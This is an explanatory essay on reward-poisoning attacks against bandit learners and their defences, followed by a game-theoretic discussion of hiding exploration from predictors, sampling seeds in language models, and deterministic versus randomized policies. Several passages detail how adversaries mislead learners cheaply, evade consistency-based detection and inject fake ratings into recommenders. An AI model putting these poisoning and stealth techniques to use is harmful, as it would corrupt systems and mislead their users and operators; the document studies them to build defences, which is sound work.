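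Zuo also proved lower bounds on the total change to rewards that a successful attack requires. The bound for UCB is again of order √(log T), so Zuo's attack is nearly optimal. The bound for epsilon-exploration is of order log T, so the original attack on that learner already changed rewards by about as little as possible. Suppose there are two arms with a gap of Δ and the learner explores each with probability c/t. If the adversary changes rewards by no more than cΔ ln(T)/6 in total, then for large enough T the learner pulls the better arm in more than a quarter of rounds with probability 0.8. This is because exploration produces about c ln T samples of the better arm regardless of the learner's estimates, and the adversary has to lower each sample by about Δ.

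An earlier version of the paper, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020), suggested that UCB might be the easiest algorithm to exploit, compared with randomized ones such as epsilon-exploration. Later results on Thompson sampling make randomness look less important. Thompson sampling randomizes but rarely tries an arm whose average is low enough, and its attack cost also grows only as about √(log T). With noise of 1 and a gap of 1, the cost of Zuo's attack was 19.7 against Thompson sampling and 15.9 against UCB. Epsilon-exploration has a higher attack cost because it keeps sampling every arm regardless of the estimates. The protection is still slight, since log T is only about 14 for a million rounds.

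### Why good learners are cheap to mislead

Suppose the adversary makes arm B appear to give a reward with probability 0.4 when the true probability is 0.6. The learner then sees exactly what it would see if B were the worse arm. A good learner would rarely pull B, and the adversary needs to tamper only when it does. So the better a learner is at avoiding bad arms, the less tampering it takes to mislead it. Zuo cites a general version of this result by He and colleagues. If a learner's regret is R when nobody interferes, an adversary that sees the learner's choices can make the regret grow in proportion to T with a budget proportional to R.

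This also applies to learners designed for hostile environments. EXP3, the randomized algorithm that Arora and colleagues' opponent simulated, guarantees low regret for any fixed sequence of losses. Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, show how an adversary can exploit this guarantee. Their adversary reports the maximum loss of 1 whenever the learner picks any arm other than the target. This makes the target the best arm according to the reported losses, and because the guarantee holds for those losses, the learner has to pick the target nearly always. The adversary needs to know how fast the learner's regret grows, but not which algorithm the learner uses.

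In one simulation, the target arm had a loss of 0.5 in every round and the other arm a loss of 0. Over a million rounds, EXP3 picked the target arm 1.5% of the time without interference and 98.5% under attack. The attacker changed the losses by about 14,500 in total, or 1 for each time the learner picked the other arm. Attacking epsilon-exploration at a rate of 1/t would require a far smaller total change, because EXP3 tries the other arm much more often.

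Ma and Zhou also tested a version of EXP3 designed to withstand tampering, which requires an assumed budget for the adversary, set in advance. They made the adversary's task harder by giving the target the maximum loss in every round. Standard EXP3 picked the target in 92.4% of a million rounds. The robust version picked it in 89.7% of rounds with an assumed budget of 1,000, and in 50.7% with an assumed budget of about 250,000, about the same rate as a coin toss.

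Low regret may be the wrong goal for a defence here. Ma and Zhou describe one arm with a constant loss of 1 and another whose loss is smaller by 1/√T. A learner that always picked the worse arm would have a regret of only √T, which is compatible with EXP3's guarantee. The seller of a slightly inferior product could therefore get nearly all of a shop's recommendations without the shop's algorithm exceeding its regret bound.

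### Adversaries that must commit first

The adversaries described so far see which arm the learner has pulled before they act. Jun and colleagues contrast their set-up with a concurrent paper by Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, in which the adversary must prepare its changes to all the arms before the learner chooses. Because it acts before the choice, this adversary is at best a distribution-reading predictor. Its largest change in each round counts toward the total corruption, even if the learner does not pull that arm.

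Randomizing helps much more against this adversary. In the example with arms A and B, the adversary would have to blank out B's payments in every round to be sure of catching the few exploratory pulls. Over a million rounds, this would cost about $600,000 instead of $5. UCB doesn't get this benefit, because anyone who knows the learner's past rewards can work out its next pull and alter only that arm's payment.

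Even a randomizing learner is poorly protected if it does most of its exploring early. If it explores at a rate of 1/t, about half of its exploration in a million rounds falls in the first thousand. The adversary could blank out B's payments in only those thousand rounds for about 600 dollars. After a million rounds, B's average would typically still be around 0.3, well below A's.

Lykouris and colleagues designed a learner that copes better with tampering. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) describes it as running several layers of an arm-elimination algorithm, with wider margins of error to tolerate some false rewards. Its regret grows in proportion to the amount of tampering. Gupta and colleagues later achieved lower regret with a learner that eliminates arms in phases and is designed to avoid discarding a good one too early.

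Other researchers have looked for similar guarantees against an adversary that sees the chosen arm. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) studies bandits in which an arm's expected reward is a linear function of its known features. The adversary knows everything about the problem, including the noise in each reward, but has a limited total budget. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2025) develops learners for ordinary bandits whose regret rises gradually with the amount of tampering, and describes the problem as still largely unexplored. The result of He and colleagues implies that any such learner must incur more regret when nobody interferes if it is to withstand a larger budget.

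### Outlasting the adversary

Zuo's defence accepts that loss and aims for a fixed share of the best possible reward, such as 95%. The learner uses constant epsilon-exploration, pulling each arm other than the one it currently estimates to be best with probability ρ. An adversary with a total budget of C can hide a gap of Δ only until the learner has pulled the better arm about C/Δ times, which takes at most about C/(ρΔ) rounds. If the budget grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the learner eventually finds the better arm.

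In Zuo's test, the two arms gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and the adversary could turn up to 1,000 of the better arm's rewards into zeros. The learner therefore needs about 1,000/0.3, or 3,300, pulls of the better arm before that arm's average overtakes the other's. This takes about 33,000 rounds at ρ = 0.1 and 330,000 at ρ = 0.01, which is longer than the test's 100,000 rounds. But after finding the better arm, the learner with ρ = 0.1 keeps losing 0.03 in reward per round. Zuo's simulations show the same trade-off between finding the better arm quickly and collecting more reward later, both for this defence and for a second one, a softmax rule.

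The randomness in this defence adds little protection. An adversary that sees every pull gains nothing from predicting it, so a learner that tried each arm equally often on a published schedule should be about as hard to mislead. If the adversary had to choose its alterations before seeing the pulls, the same schedule would make the learner much easier to mislead, because it would reveal which rounds to alter.

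Some environments protect the learner without extra exploration. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, in some linear bandits, an adversary cannot succeed with only a little tampering. Suppose one arm delivers one unit of some good and another delivers two, and the learner knows this but not what a unit is worth. The adversary wants the learner to choose the single unit. Each time the learner does so, it sees the unit's true value and can infer that two units are worth twice as much. A few false reports about the other arm cannot outweigh this evidence. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) studies the same question for linear Markov decision processes, in which actions also affect later states.

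### Detecting false rewards

A learner can also check its records for signs of tampering. Wang and colleagues propose that after each pull, the learner compute an interval extending β(n) on either side of the arm's average reward, where n is the number of times it has pulled that arm. If an arm's rewards all come from one distribution, every interval should contain the arm's true mean. The learner raises an alarm if any two of an arm's intervals don't overlap. The probability of a false alarm over the whole run is at most δ, which the learner chooses.

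This test easily detects Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB, because the attack leaves an arm's first reward unchanged and then lowers the arm's average reward far below it. When Wang and colleagues simulated the attack with 10 and 30 arms, the test detected it with high probability.

A more careful adversary lowers an arm's rewards by the same amount from the first pull onwards. The record then looks just like that of a worse arm, so a consistency test cannot detect the tampering. This is harder with the arm that the learner pulls first, because the adversary does not yet know how that arm's reward compares with the others. Wang and colleagues' adversary leaves this first reward unchanged, and can later lower the arm's average to at most about β(1) below it without causing an alarm.

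Against UCB and epsilon-exploration, an undetected attack can therefore succeed if the first reward exceeds the target's mean by less than β(1). If the difference is larger, the attack will very probably either fail or cause an alarm. With noise of 0.1, ten arms and δ = 0.05, β(1) is about 0.36, well above the gap of 0.1 in Jun and colleagues' simulation. The test makes it hard to promote a much worse arm, but a seller may still be able to promote a slightly inferior product undetected.

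The learner's own randomness can make detection harder. Wang and colleagues construct learners that perform well in ordinary conditions but can almost always be misled by an adversary without noticing. They prove that an adversary cannot do this to a class of learners with limited randomness, which includes UCB. Their detection test assumes that an arm's rewards never drift, so a news article that readers gradually tire of could trigger a false alarm. They leave open what the learner should do after an alarm.

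### Fake records and trained defences

Few real adversaries can change a reward before the learner sees it. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that recommends restaurants, where an attacker cannot overwrite customers' ratings but can add ratings from fake accounts. The paper's adversary can therefore only add records, and each must be a valid rating. Unlike Jun and colleagues' adversary, however, it can add a record for any arm at any time, including arms the learner has not just pulled.

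Against UCB, the adversary waits until the learner has pulled an arm a certain number of times and then adds fake ratings of the lowest possible value. These lower the arm's average and, because UCB counts them as pulls, also shrink the bonus that would make it try the arm again. The number of fake ratings needed grows only as log T.

Zeng and colleagues tested this on ten films from MovieLens, a public film-ratings dataset, with simulated users whose average ratings matched the real ones. The adversary promoted the least popular film, and UCB chose it in 99.68% of a million rounds. Nearly all the other choices were the roughly 350 pulls of each rival film that the adversary waits for. Adding the fake ratings in batches of at most ten, which might attract less notice, worked equally well. When the adversary added the same number of fake ratings at random times, UCB chose the target only 0.02%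 of the time, presumably because genuine ratings of the popular films already far outnumbered the fake ones.

Genuine ratings that the learner did not prompt can weaken the attack. If customers regularly rate restaurants that the app did not recommend, the adversary may have to keep adding fake ratings at a steady rate. The learner then gets about as much protection as constant exploration would provide, without making bad recommendations. However, Zeng and colleagues' learner accepts every record it receives, and they did not test their attack against filtering or auditing. They also cite a 2026 paper by some of the same researchers, which shows that an attack can succeed even if the target's mean is the lowest possible reward.

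Besides tampering with rewards, attackers can change which arm the learner pulls or the information it sees before choosing. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) reviews such attacks, but it studies false data in offline reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training language models on people's preferences. The offline learner works from a fixed dataset, so it has no exploration rounds to attack.

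Another recent approach exposes a learner to tampering during training. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) train a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, from scratch on many small decision tasks, until it can infer a good action from a record of earlier actions and rewards. After training, the network no longer changes and learns only by reading this record, so false rewards can still mislead it. They therefore train it against a population of adversaries that learn to reduce its true reward.

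In bandit tasks, the trained learner did significantly better under attack than standard algorithms, including some designed to resist tampering. It also did better against adversaries that adapt to its past behaviour and in tasks with several states. But these adversaries can alter rewards only in a random fraction of rounds, so they cannot concentrate on exploration rounds. Jun and colleagues' attack needs so little tampering because it does concentrate on those rounds, so the result may not hold against it.

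All of these experiments use simulated environments rather than deployed recommenders. Sasnauskas and colleagues' learner has the same architecture as the language model GPT-2 but was never trained on text. A language model that picks actions by reading past rewards in its prompt could have the same weakness, but they did not test one.

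## Whether exploration can be hidden from a predictor

An adversary that must tamper before the learner acts wastes most of its tampering budget if it cannot tell which rounds are exploratory. Secrecy can also protect an agent from a predictor, but how much it helps depends on whether the agent hides which rounds are exploratory, which action it will draw, or that it has an exploration rule.

An agent can hide some facts about its exploration while revealing others. If it normally cooperates, it can keep its next exploratory defection secret until it happens, but the opponent then sees the defection and knows that it was unusual. If it normally plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an exploratory rock looks like any other rock, so even its past exploration stays hidden. If it publishes a schedule but chooses its actions at random in the scheduled rounds,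 the opponent knows when it will explore but not what it will do. In all these cases, anyone who reads the agent's code can find the rule it follows. Hiding exploration beforehand also doesn't help against the troll in Troll Bridge, which can tell why the agent is crossing.

### What each source of randomness protects

An agent can consult a physical device, such as a detector of radioactive decay, at the moment it acts. A predictor cannot compute the device's reading from the agent's code, however powerful its computers are. This protection assumes that quantum events are unpredictable, and one commenter on *Musings on Exploration* imagines a deeper theory under which they are predictable.

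Most programs instead use a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic procedure that turns a short starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Anyone who knows the generator and the seed can reproduce every draw. If the seed is secret, a predictor can still try every possible seed and discard those that don't fit the agent's past moves.

Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, analyze how much an agent loses when its randomness is limited. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a dollar from the other if the coins match and loses a dollar if they differ. In equilibrium, both choose at random in every round, which takes each player n random bits over n rounds. Suppose the agent has only b random bits, fewer than n, and generates all its moves from them. Its opponent lists all 2^b sequences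 the agent might play. In each round, the opponent predicts the move that most of the remaining sequences give, then crosses out the sequences that were wrong.

If a fraction p of the remaining sequences agree on the next move, the opponent wins 2p − 1 dollars on average. It also learns, on average,

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits about the seed. The dollars and the bits always add up to at least 1. When the sequences are evenly split, the opponent wins nothing on average but learns a full bit. When they all agree, it learns nothing but wins a dollar. There are only b bits to learn, so over n rounds the opponent wins at least n − b dollars on average. Against an agent with a 128-bit seed, that is at least 872 dollars in 1,000 rounds.

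The computing power needed to find a seed by brute force depends on the seed's length. A 128-bit seed has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a machine that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to check them all. A 32-bit seed has only 4.3 billion possible values, which an ordinary computer can search.

A long seed is not enough if the generator has a weakness that lets a predictor avoid the search. Cryptographic generators are supposed to have no such weakness, so that no polynomial-time predictor (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length) can guess the next bit noticeably better than by tossing a coin. Budinich and Fortnow show that players facing such opponents can come very close to equilibrium with far fewer random bits than rounds (a thousand for a million rounds, say) if and only if one-way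 functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, call the existence of one-way functions the major open problem of cryptography.

An agent with more computing power than its predictor needs even less randomness. Under further assumptions, Budinich and Fortnow reduce the number of random bits one player needs to an amount proportional to log n, if the opponent's running time has a limit known in advance. But so few bits have few possible values, and an opponent that exceeds the limit can try them all.

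| Source of the agent's randomness | Predictor without the seed, limited computing power | Predictor without the seed, unlimited computing power | Predictor with the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical device, read when the agent acts | Cannot foresee the draw | Cannot foresee the draw | There is no seed |
| Cryptographic generator, long secret seed | Cannot foresee the draw | Foresees it after watching some draws | Foresees it |
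| Any generator, short secret seed | Foresees it after watching some draws | Foresees it after watching some draws | Foresees it |

The second row rests on assumptions, as recent results remind us. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms. They proposed a faster move to post-quantum standards, which replace methods of exchanging keys and signing messages, so the weaknesses may not involve random generators. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had earlier reported a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a cipher that some generators use, but the attack affects no system in use.

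Exploration is also easier to protect than encrypted mail, because the random draw only has to stay secret until the agent acts. A predictor that recovers a seed years later can't use it to predict new draws if the agent has since replaced it.

Hubáček and colleagues extend the need for n random bits, up to a constant factor, to every repeated two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In other games, a fixed number of random bits is enough, however long the game lasts, if each player has some equilibrium that gives them more than the worst payoff the others could force on them. The players can then mostly follow a predictable schedule, because they can punish anyone who departs from it.

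### A private draw does not hide the rule

If the agent's random draws are private, a predictor cannot tell in advance which rounds the agent will explore in. Like Nozick's predictor, it can still penalize the agent in every round for having an exploration rule. It can find the rule by reading the agent's source code, or by running the agent repeatedly and looking for an unusual action.

Suppose the agent departs from its usual action with probability epsilon, independently in each run. One run shows nothing unusual with probability 1 − epsilon, and n runs all show nothing unusual with probability (1 − epsilon)^n. The chance of seeing at least one departure is therefore

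1 − (1 − epsilon)^n.

If an agent explores at a rate of 0.01, a predictor has a 63% chance of seeing it explore at least once in 100 runs, and a 99.3% chance in 500. For a 95% chance of detection at exploration rate epsilon, the predictor needs about 3/epsilon runs, which is 300 at a rate of 0.01 and three million at a rate of one in a million.

A predictor could apply a version of Nozick's rule by filling the opaque box only if the agent takes one box in all n runs. With the usual prizes, the agent averages

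1,000,000 × (1 − epsilon)^n + 1,000 × epsilon

dollars. With epsilon at 0.01, that is 990,010 dollars for one run, about 366,000 for 100 and about 6,600 for 500. Extra runs helped the exploring agent when the predictor went by the majority, but here they hurt it. To find the box full 99% of the time against 500 runs, it could take both boxes only about once in 50,000 rounds.

No number of simulations can prove that an agent's departure rate is zero, though. After 500 runs without a departure, the predictor still cannot rule out a rate below about 0.6%. It can confirm a rate of zero only by reading the code, so the designer of a deterministic agent has a reason to publish it. A departure doesn't prove that the agent explores either, since the agent may be mixing its actions for strategic reasons.

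A designer can also make the agent harder to analyse. Kovařík and colleagues note that Bob, whose program Alice may inspect, could deliberately obscure its design if the two were enemies. If he wanted her trust, he might instead make the program easier to read, or even pay part of her inspection costs. Obscure code is harder to read, but it does little to stop someone who can run the program. Kovařík and colleagues also prove that in some games where Bob needs privacy, both players do better when Alice can learn only the probabilities of his actions than when she can learn which action the random draw selects.

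### Exploring ever more rarely

The agent could try to escape detection by letting its exploration rate fall. Suppose it explores visibly with probability 1/t in round t. The chance that it doesn't explore at all between rounds T + 1 and 2T is

T/(T + 1) × (T + 1)/(T + 2) × … × (2T − 1)/(2T) = 1/2,

because everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. An observer who starts watching after a million rounds therefore has an even chance of seeing an exploration in the next million, and a 95% chance within the next 19 million. A predictor that can simulate the agent from the beginning needs far less patience. A single run of rounds 2 to 1,000 reveals at least one exploration with probability 99.9%.

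Scott Garrabrant's idea of density-zero exploration, which another researcher wrote up in 2017, is to explore at a rate that falls to zero but has an infinite sum, such as 1/n on day n. An agent that explored much less than this might stop learning, because a rich trader in a logical inductor's market could afford to bet against a good action forever.

Exploration rates can have an infinite sum over all days but a finite sum over the important ones. Suppose the important decisions fall on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The exploration rates on those days are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1, so the agent explores on average only once across all the important days. A hostile trader that bets against the good action only on those days risks a limited amount of money and can mislead the agent on every one of them.

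The problem is worse if the agent explores whenever the market's price for an action falls below that day's threshold, as in Garrabrant's original design. Three traders can then keep it from ever exploring on the important days. The first, who is rich, bets that the good action would turn out badly. The second keeps the price of "the agent takes the good action" just above the threshold, so the exploration rule never applies. The third makes the alternative look slightly better than worthless. The first trader never loses its bet, because the agent never takes the good action. If the second buys one share each time, it loses about 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a dollar and so on, or about one dollar in total. The third trader's losses are also limited.

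The repair spreads the exploration over every set of days that a trader could single out. It assigns a positive weight p(X) to each set X of days that an efficient program can pick out, with the weights adding up to 1. On the kth day in X, the agent explores with probability at least p(X)/k. Its total rate on day n is

the sum over all X of p(X) × Xₙ,

where Xₙ is 1/k if day n is the kth day in X, and 0 if day n is not in X. Within each infinite set X, the rates add up to at least p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite. The overall rate still falls to zero. Sets that efficient programs cannot pick out don't matter, because the market's traders are efficient programs themselves.

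For example, suppose the set of all days has weight 1/2 and the powers of 2 have weight 1/4. Counting only these two sets, the exploration rate on day 1,024, the tenth power of 2, is 0.5/1,024 + 0.25/10, or about 2.5%. On average, the agent explores about 1.4 times on powers of 2 in the first million days, and about 2.4 times by day 2^1000. The total grows without limit, but so slowly that the guarantee would be of little use to an agent with a finite lifetime.

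The repair also makes exploration easier to anticipate. On day 1,023, the same two sets give an exploration rate of only about 0.05%. A predictor that knows the weights knows that exploration is about fifty times more likely the next day, even if it can't predict the draw.

The later forum post *a difficulty with density zero exploration* points out a gap in the obvious proof that exploration continues forever when a market price sets the rate. The proof uses a trader that sells shares in "the agent explores on day n" for about 1/n dollars each. If the agent explored only finitely often, the trader would earn unlimited money, which a logical inductor rules out. But if it takes a long time to learn whether the agent explored, the trader must either keep selling and risk unlimited debt, or wait for each outcome before selling again. If waiting limits it to selling on days that are powers of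 2, it earns at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or one dollar. At a constant exploration rate of 1%, the trader could wait and still earn unlimited money, because every sale would earn a cent.

The post's author still expected exploration to continue forever, and later decided that the difficulty was minor. The difficulty disappears if, on at least some infinite subsequence of the important days, news of exploration arrives within a known and easily computed delay. The agent then explores infinitely often on that subsequence.

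### Secret bits shared by copies

Another proposal is to give an agent secrets that its copies share. Vanessa Kosoy discusses it in the comments on *Identity and quining in UDT*, a post about problems in which a predictor simulates a particular decision theory instead of the player. In one of Kosoy's examples, Omega simulates the correct theory, whatever it is, and penalizes the player for making the same choice. A deterministic follower of that theory is always penalized, much like Fiona in Yudkowsky and Soares's example. If the theory chooses at random with equal odds, using bits that Omega can't see, its followers do as well as anyone else.

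One commenter replies that Omega can predict the odds and penalize those. Kosoy answers that if Omega penalizes one particular set of odds, the agent knows which odds to avoid. The hard case is a hybrid in which Omega runs both the agent and the correct theory many times and penalizes the agent if the two sets of odds are close. Private draws don't help here, because Omega compares only the odds.

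Kosoy's solution is to give the agent a random password before Omega copies the agent. All the copies share the password, but Omega cannot read it. Suppose the password selects one of a hundred clearly different sets of odds. Omega's runs of the agent all use the same odds, while its runs of the theory use odds chosen without that password, so the two match only about one time in a hundred.

The commenter objects that this defeats the purpose of Omega being a predictor. Kosoy disagrees because the aim is a theory that does well on the widest possible natural class of problems, and that class still includes Newcomb's problem. That seems right, at least about Newcomb's problem, because a copy with the password one-boxes if the original does, so Omega can still forecast the choice by running the copy.

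The same fact makes shared bits a poor way to hide exploration. If an agent uses its password to decide when to explore, a copy of it explores in the same rounds, so a predictor that runs the copy sees the actual draw without reading the password. This helps a learner in Newcomb's problem, but in Death in Damascus the agent dies if its choice is predicted. The proposal also assumes that the predictor can run a copy but can't inspect its memory, and a predictor with full access to the program could do both.

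### Weights, seeds and outputs in language models

A language model writes by giving each possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability and then drawing one, usually with a pseudorandom generator. According to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), the token drawn depends only on the model's weights (its learned numbers), the text so far, the sampling method, the numerical details of the computation and the generator's state. A predictor that has all of these can compute the token before the model draws it.

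A predictor with the weights but not the seed can compute the exact probability of a one-token answer. If the model reasons before it acts, the probability of its final action depends on every piece of reasoning it might write first. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 10^94 sequences. These are too many to enumerate, so the predictor must estimate the probability by running the model repeatedly, and the detection formula applies. A predictor that sees only outputs needs just as many observations and may have less control over the prompts.

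Using the same random seed does not always produce the same output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that rounding can change a model's answer even when it always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* demonstrates that repeating one multiplication on the same data gives identical results every time, so the chips alone do not explain the variation. Part of the cause is that servers process requests in batches whose size affects the rounding. According to a forum summary of the Thinking Machines work, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers with standard software, and a single answer once the calculations no longer depended on the batch.

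An agent should not rely on such noise for secrecy, because a determined predictor can remove much of it. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of chip matched exactly when the seed and software were fixed. Different types of chip still produced tiny discrepancies.

Seeds can also help verify behavior after the fact. *DiFR* (2025) uses a synchronized seed to check whether a provider ran a model as promised. An agent could similarly commit to a secret seed and reveal it after acting. An opponent in a repeated game could then verify that a defection came from the exploration rule, and might be more willing to forgive it.

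Without outside help, language models are bad at drawing at random. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six models to choose one of two letters with a stated probability, from 1% to 99%. When the odds were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the likelier letter, so a designer who asked them to explore 1% of the time would get no exploration. When told to choose a letter 1% of the time, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, answering without reasoning first, chose it 56% of the time.

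Showing the models their earlier choices made the totals look better but left the sequences predictable. Gemma 4, told to choose each letter with equal probability ten times in a row, chose each exactly five times in all 48 trials. Independent coin tosses would split evenly in only about 12 of the 48. An opponent that knew this pattern and had seen nine of the choices could predict the tenth with certainty.

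Pooled results can also make a model look more random than it is. Gemma 4 played the matching side in a version of matching pennies with equal prizes, and in all 1,440 trials it chose whichever action came first in the prompt. Foster had varied the order, so each action came up half the time. An observer who saw only the actions might conclude that the model was choosing at random, but one who also saw the prompts could predict every move.

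With an external random number generator, the models could largely follow stated odds. Their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what chance alone would produce. But in the game the models could choose whether to use the generator, and some mostly didn't. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions when the prizes were equal but in only 7% when one of its own prizes was larger. Foster estimates that an opponent who had studied the models' choices could earn about 4 to 14% more than in equilibrium against four of the six. Against Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. A designer who wants a model to explore at a given rate would therefore do better to have a separate program make the draw.

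Earlier experiments support this. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) finds that training a raw model to be an assistant makes it less random and easier for a deterministic opponent to beat. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) tested five models and found that the weaker ones played almost deterministically whatever the prompt. Stronger ones randomized more when told that playing each move equally often was the equilibrium.

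*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that powerful models can produce fairly good random numbers by working through the steps of a pseudorandom generator in their reasoning. This is slow, and the model must keep track of the generator's state from one call to the next. The draw also appears in the reasoning, so anyone who reads that text before the model acts can see it.

A predictor may learn something about a model without observing it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) measured how often models abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back, across the subjects of a standard knowledge test. The average behaviour of other models predicted in which subjects a given model would do this, with a correlation of 0.37. The model's own forecast, made after seeing the exact questions, had a correlation of 0.20. A correlation of 0.37 accounts for about 14% of the variation between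 subjects, so a predictor would still have to run the model or watch it act to get accurate odds.

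## When a deterministic policy is better

An agent that cannot keep its random draws secret, or is bad at randomizing, may do better with a deterministic policy. If the agent has nothing left to learn about how its environment responds, whether it should randomize depends on the kind of predictor it faces and on the payoffs. Let u(a,b) be the agent's payoff for doing a when the predictor has forecast b. With the usual prizes in Newcomb's problem, for example, u(two-box, one-box) is $1,001,000.

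### Predictors that see the draw

A draw-seeing predictor's forecast always matches the agent's action, so the agent only receives payoffs of the form u(a,a). A policy's value is the average of these payoffs, weighted by the probability of each action. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so some deterministic policy does at least as well as any randomized one. The same is true if the forecast is right with a fixed probability, because the expected payoff still depends only on the action drawn.

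Randomizing can even cost money here. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes a version in which the man values his life at 1,000 dollars, going to Aleppo costs him one dollar, and Death foresees the result of any coin he tosses in his head. On one account of causal decision theory, his deliberation ends with a 0.5005 probability of staying and a 0.4995 probability of fleeing. He dies either way, but this mixture costs him about 50 cents on average, while staying for certain would cost him nothing.

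Levinstein and Soares also give a case in which the best action looks like the worst one. The man can now also climb Mount Olympus. The climb is worth 500 if Death is there, because the man gets to talk to the gods after dying, and −1 if Death is elsewhere. Each city is worth 0 if Death is there and 1,000 if Death is elsewhere. Wherever Death is, each city is worth more than the mountain, so causal decision theory never recommends the climb. But Death will be wherever the man goes, so he can actually get only 0 in either city or 500 on the mountain, and he should climb.

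### Predictors that sample

Against a sampling predictor, the agent's action and the forecast are separate draws from the same policy. With two actions, and probability p on action 1, the policy is worth

V(p) = p² u(1,1) + (1 − p)² u(2,2) + p(1 − p) [u(1,2) + u(2,1)].

This is a quadratic in p, and the coefficient of p² is

C = u(1,1) + u(2,2) − u(1,2) − u(2,1).

If C is positive, the graph of V is shaped like a bowl, so its highest point is at p = 0 or p = 1 and a deterministic policy is best. If C is zero, the graph is a straight line, so some deterministic policy is at least as good as any randomizing one. If C is negative, the graph is shaped like a hill, and its highest point may lie between p = 0 and p = 1.

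The first three rows below use the payoffs of Bell and colleagues. The last row is the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, played against a separate run of the agent's own policy.

| Problem | u(1,1) and u(2,2) | u(1,2) and u(2,1) | C | Best policy | Its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 10 and 5 | 0 and 15 | 0 | Always one-box | 10 |
| Coordination game | 2 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 3 | Always choose a | 2 |
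| Death in Damascus | 0 and 0 | 10 and 10 | −20 | Toss a fair coin | 5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 and 1 | 0 and 5 | −1 | Always cooperate | 3 |

The prisoner's dilemma shows that a negative C is not enough to make mixing worthwhile. V is a weighted average of the two payoffs for a correct forecast and the average of the two payoffs for a wrong one. Mixing is best exactly when the wrong-forecast average is larger than both correct-forecast payoffs. In Death in Damascus, that average is 10 and both correct-forecast payoffs are 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average is 2.5, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. If a lone defector got 7 instead of 5, the average would be 3.5, and the agent would do best to cooperate with probability 5/6, for an expected payoff of about 3.08.

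In the coordination game, choosing a with probability 1/3 is one of the three ratifiable policies, but its value of 2/3 is the lowest of any policy. An agent that settled on it would gain by either raising or lowering that probability.

The formula also gives the price of a little exploration. An agent that normally takes action 1 and switches to action 2 with probability epsilon loses

epsilon × [2u(1,1) − u(1,2) − u(2,1)] − C × epsilon².

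For Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes, the loss from exploration is 999,000 × epsilon, as found earlier. In the coordination game with epsilon at 0.01, the loss is about 0.04 with the sampling partner but only 0.01 with a partner that sees the agent's draw. The loss is larger with the sampling partner because that partner fails to match the agent's exploratory moves and also makes its own. In Death in Damascus the loss is negative, since any randomness gives the man some chance of surviving.

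With more than two actions, V is still a weighted average of the payoffs for correct forecasts and an average payoff for each pair of actions. The pair average is the mean of the two payoffs the agent gets when it takes one action and the predictor expects the other. A deterministic policy is therefore best whenever no pair average exceeds the highest payoff for a correct forecast. If one does, the designer has to calculate the maximum of V.

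### Predictors that read the odds

No such test exists in general for predictors that read the agent's action probabilities, because they can respond to those probabilities in any way. Under Nozick's rule, even slight randomization is ruinous, but it slightly increases the agent's payoff when the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's more likely action. In one of Bell and colleagues' environments, the only good policies are close to an even mix of actions.

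Knowing the predictor's motives helps determine whether the agent should randomize. If the predictor's response is fixed, the agent's average payoff is a straight line when plotted against its odds. A hostile predictor picks the response that is worst for the agent, so the agent gets the lowest of several lines, which may peak in the middle. For example, if Death reads a man's odds of going to each of two cities and goes to the likelier one, the man survives only if he goes to the other. His chance of survival is highest, at one half, when the two cities are equally likely. A friendly predictor picks the response that is best for the agent, so the agent gets the highest of several lines, which always has a maximum at an end, where the agent doesn't randomize. A partner that wants to coordinate therefore gives the agent no reason to randomize.

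Many real predictors pursue their own interests and are neither friendly nor hostile. Economists have studied such cases since 1934, when Heinrich von Stackelberg showed that a firm can profit by committing to a production quantity before its rival chooses. A player can also commit to choosing among actions with set probabilities. In the following game, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the leader, who commits first, and the second is the payoff to the follower, who responds.

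| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

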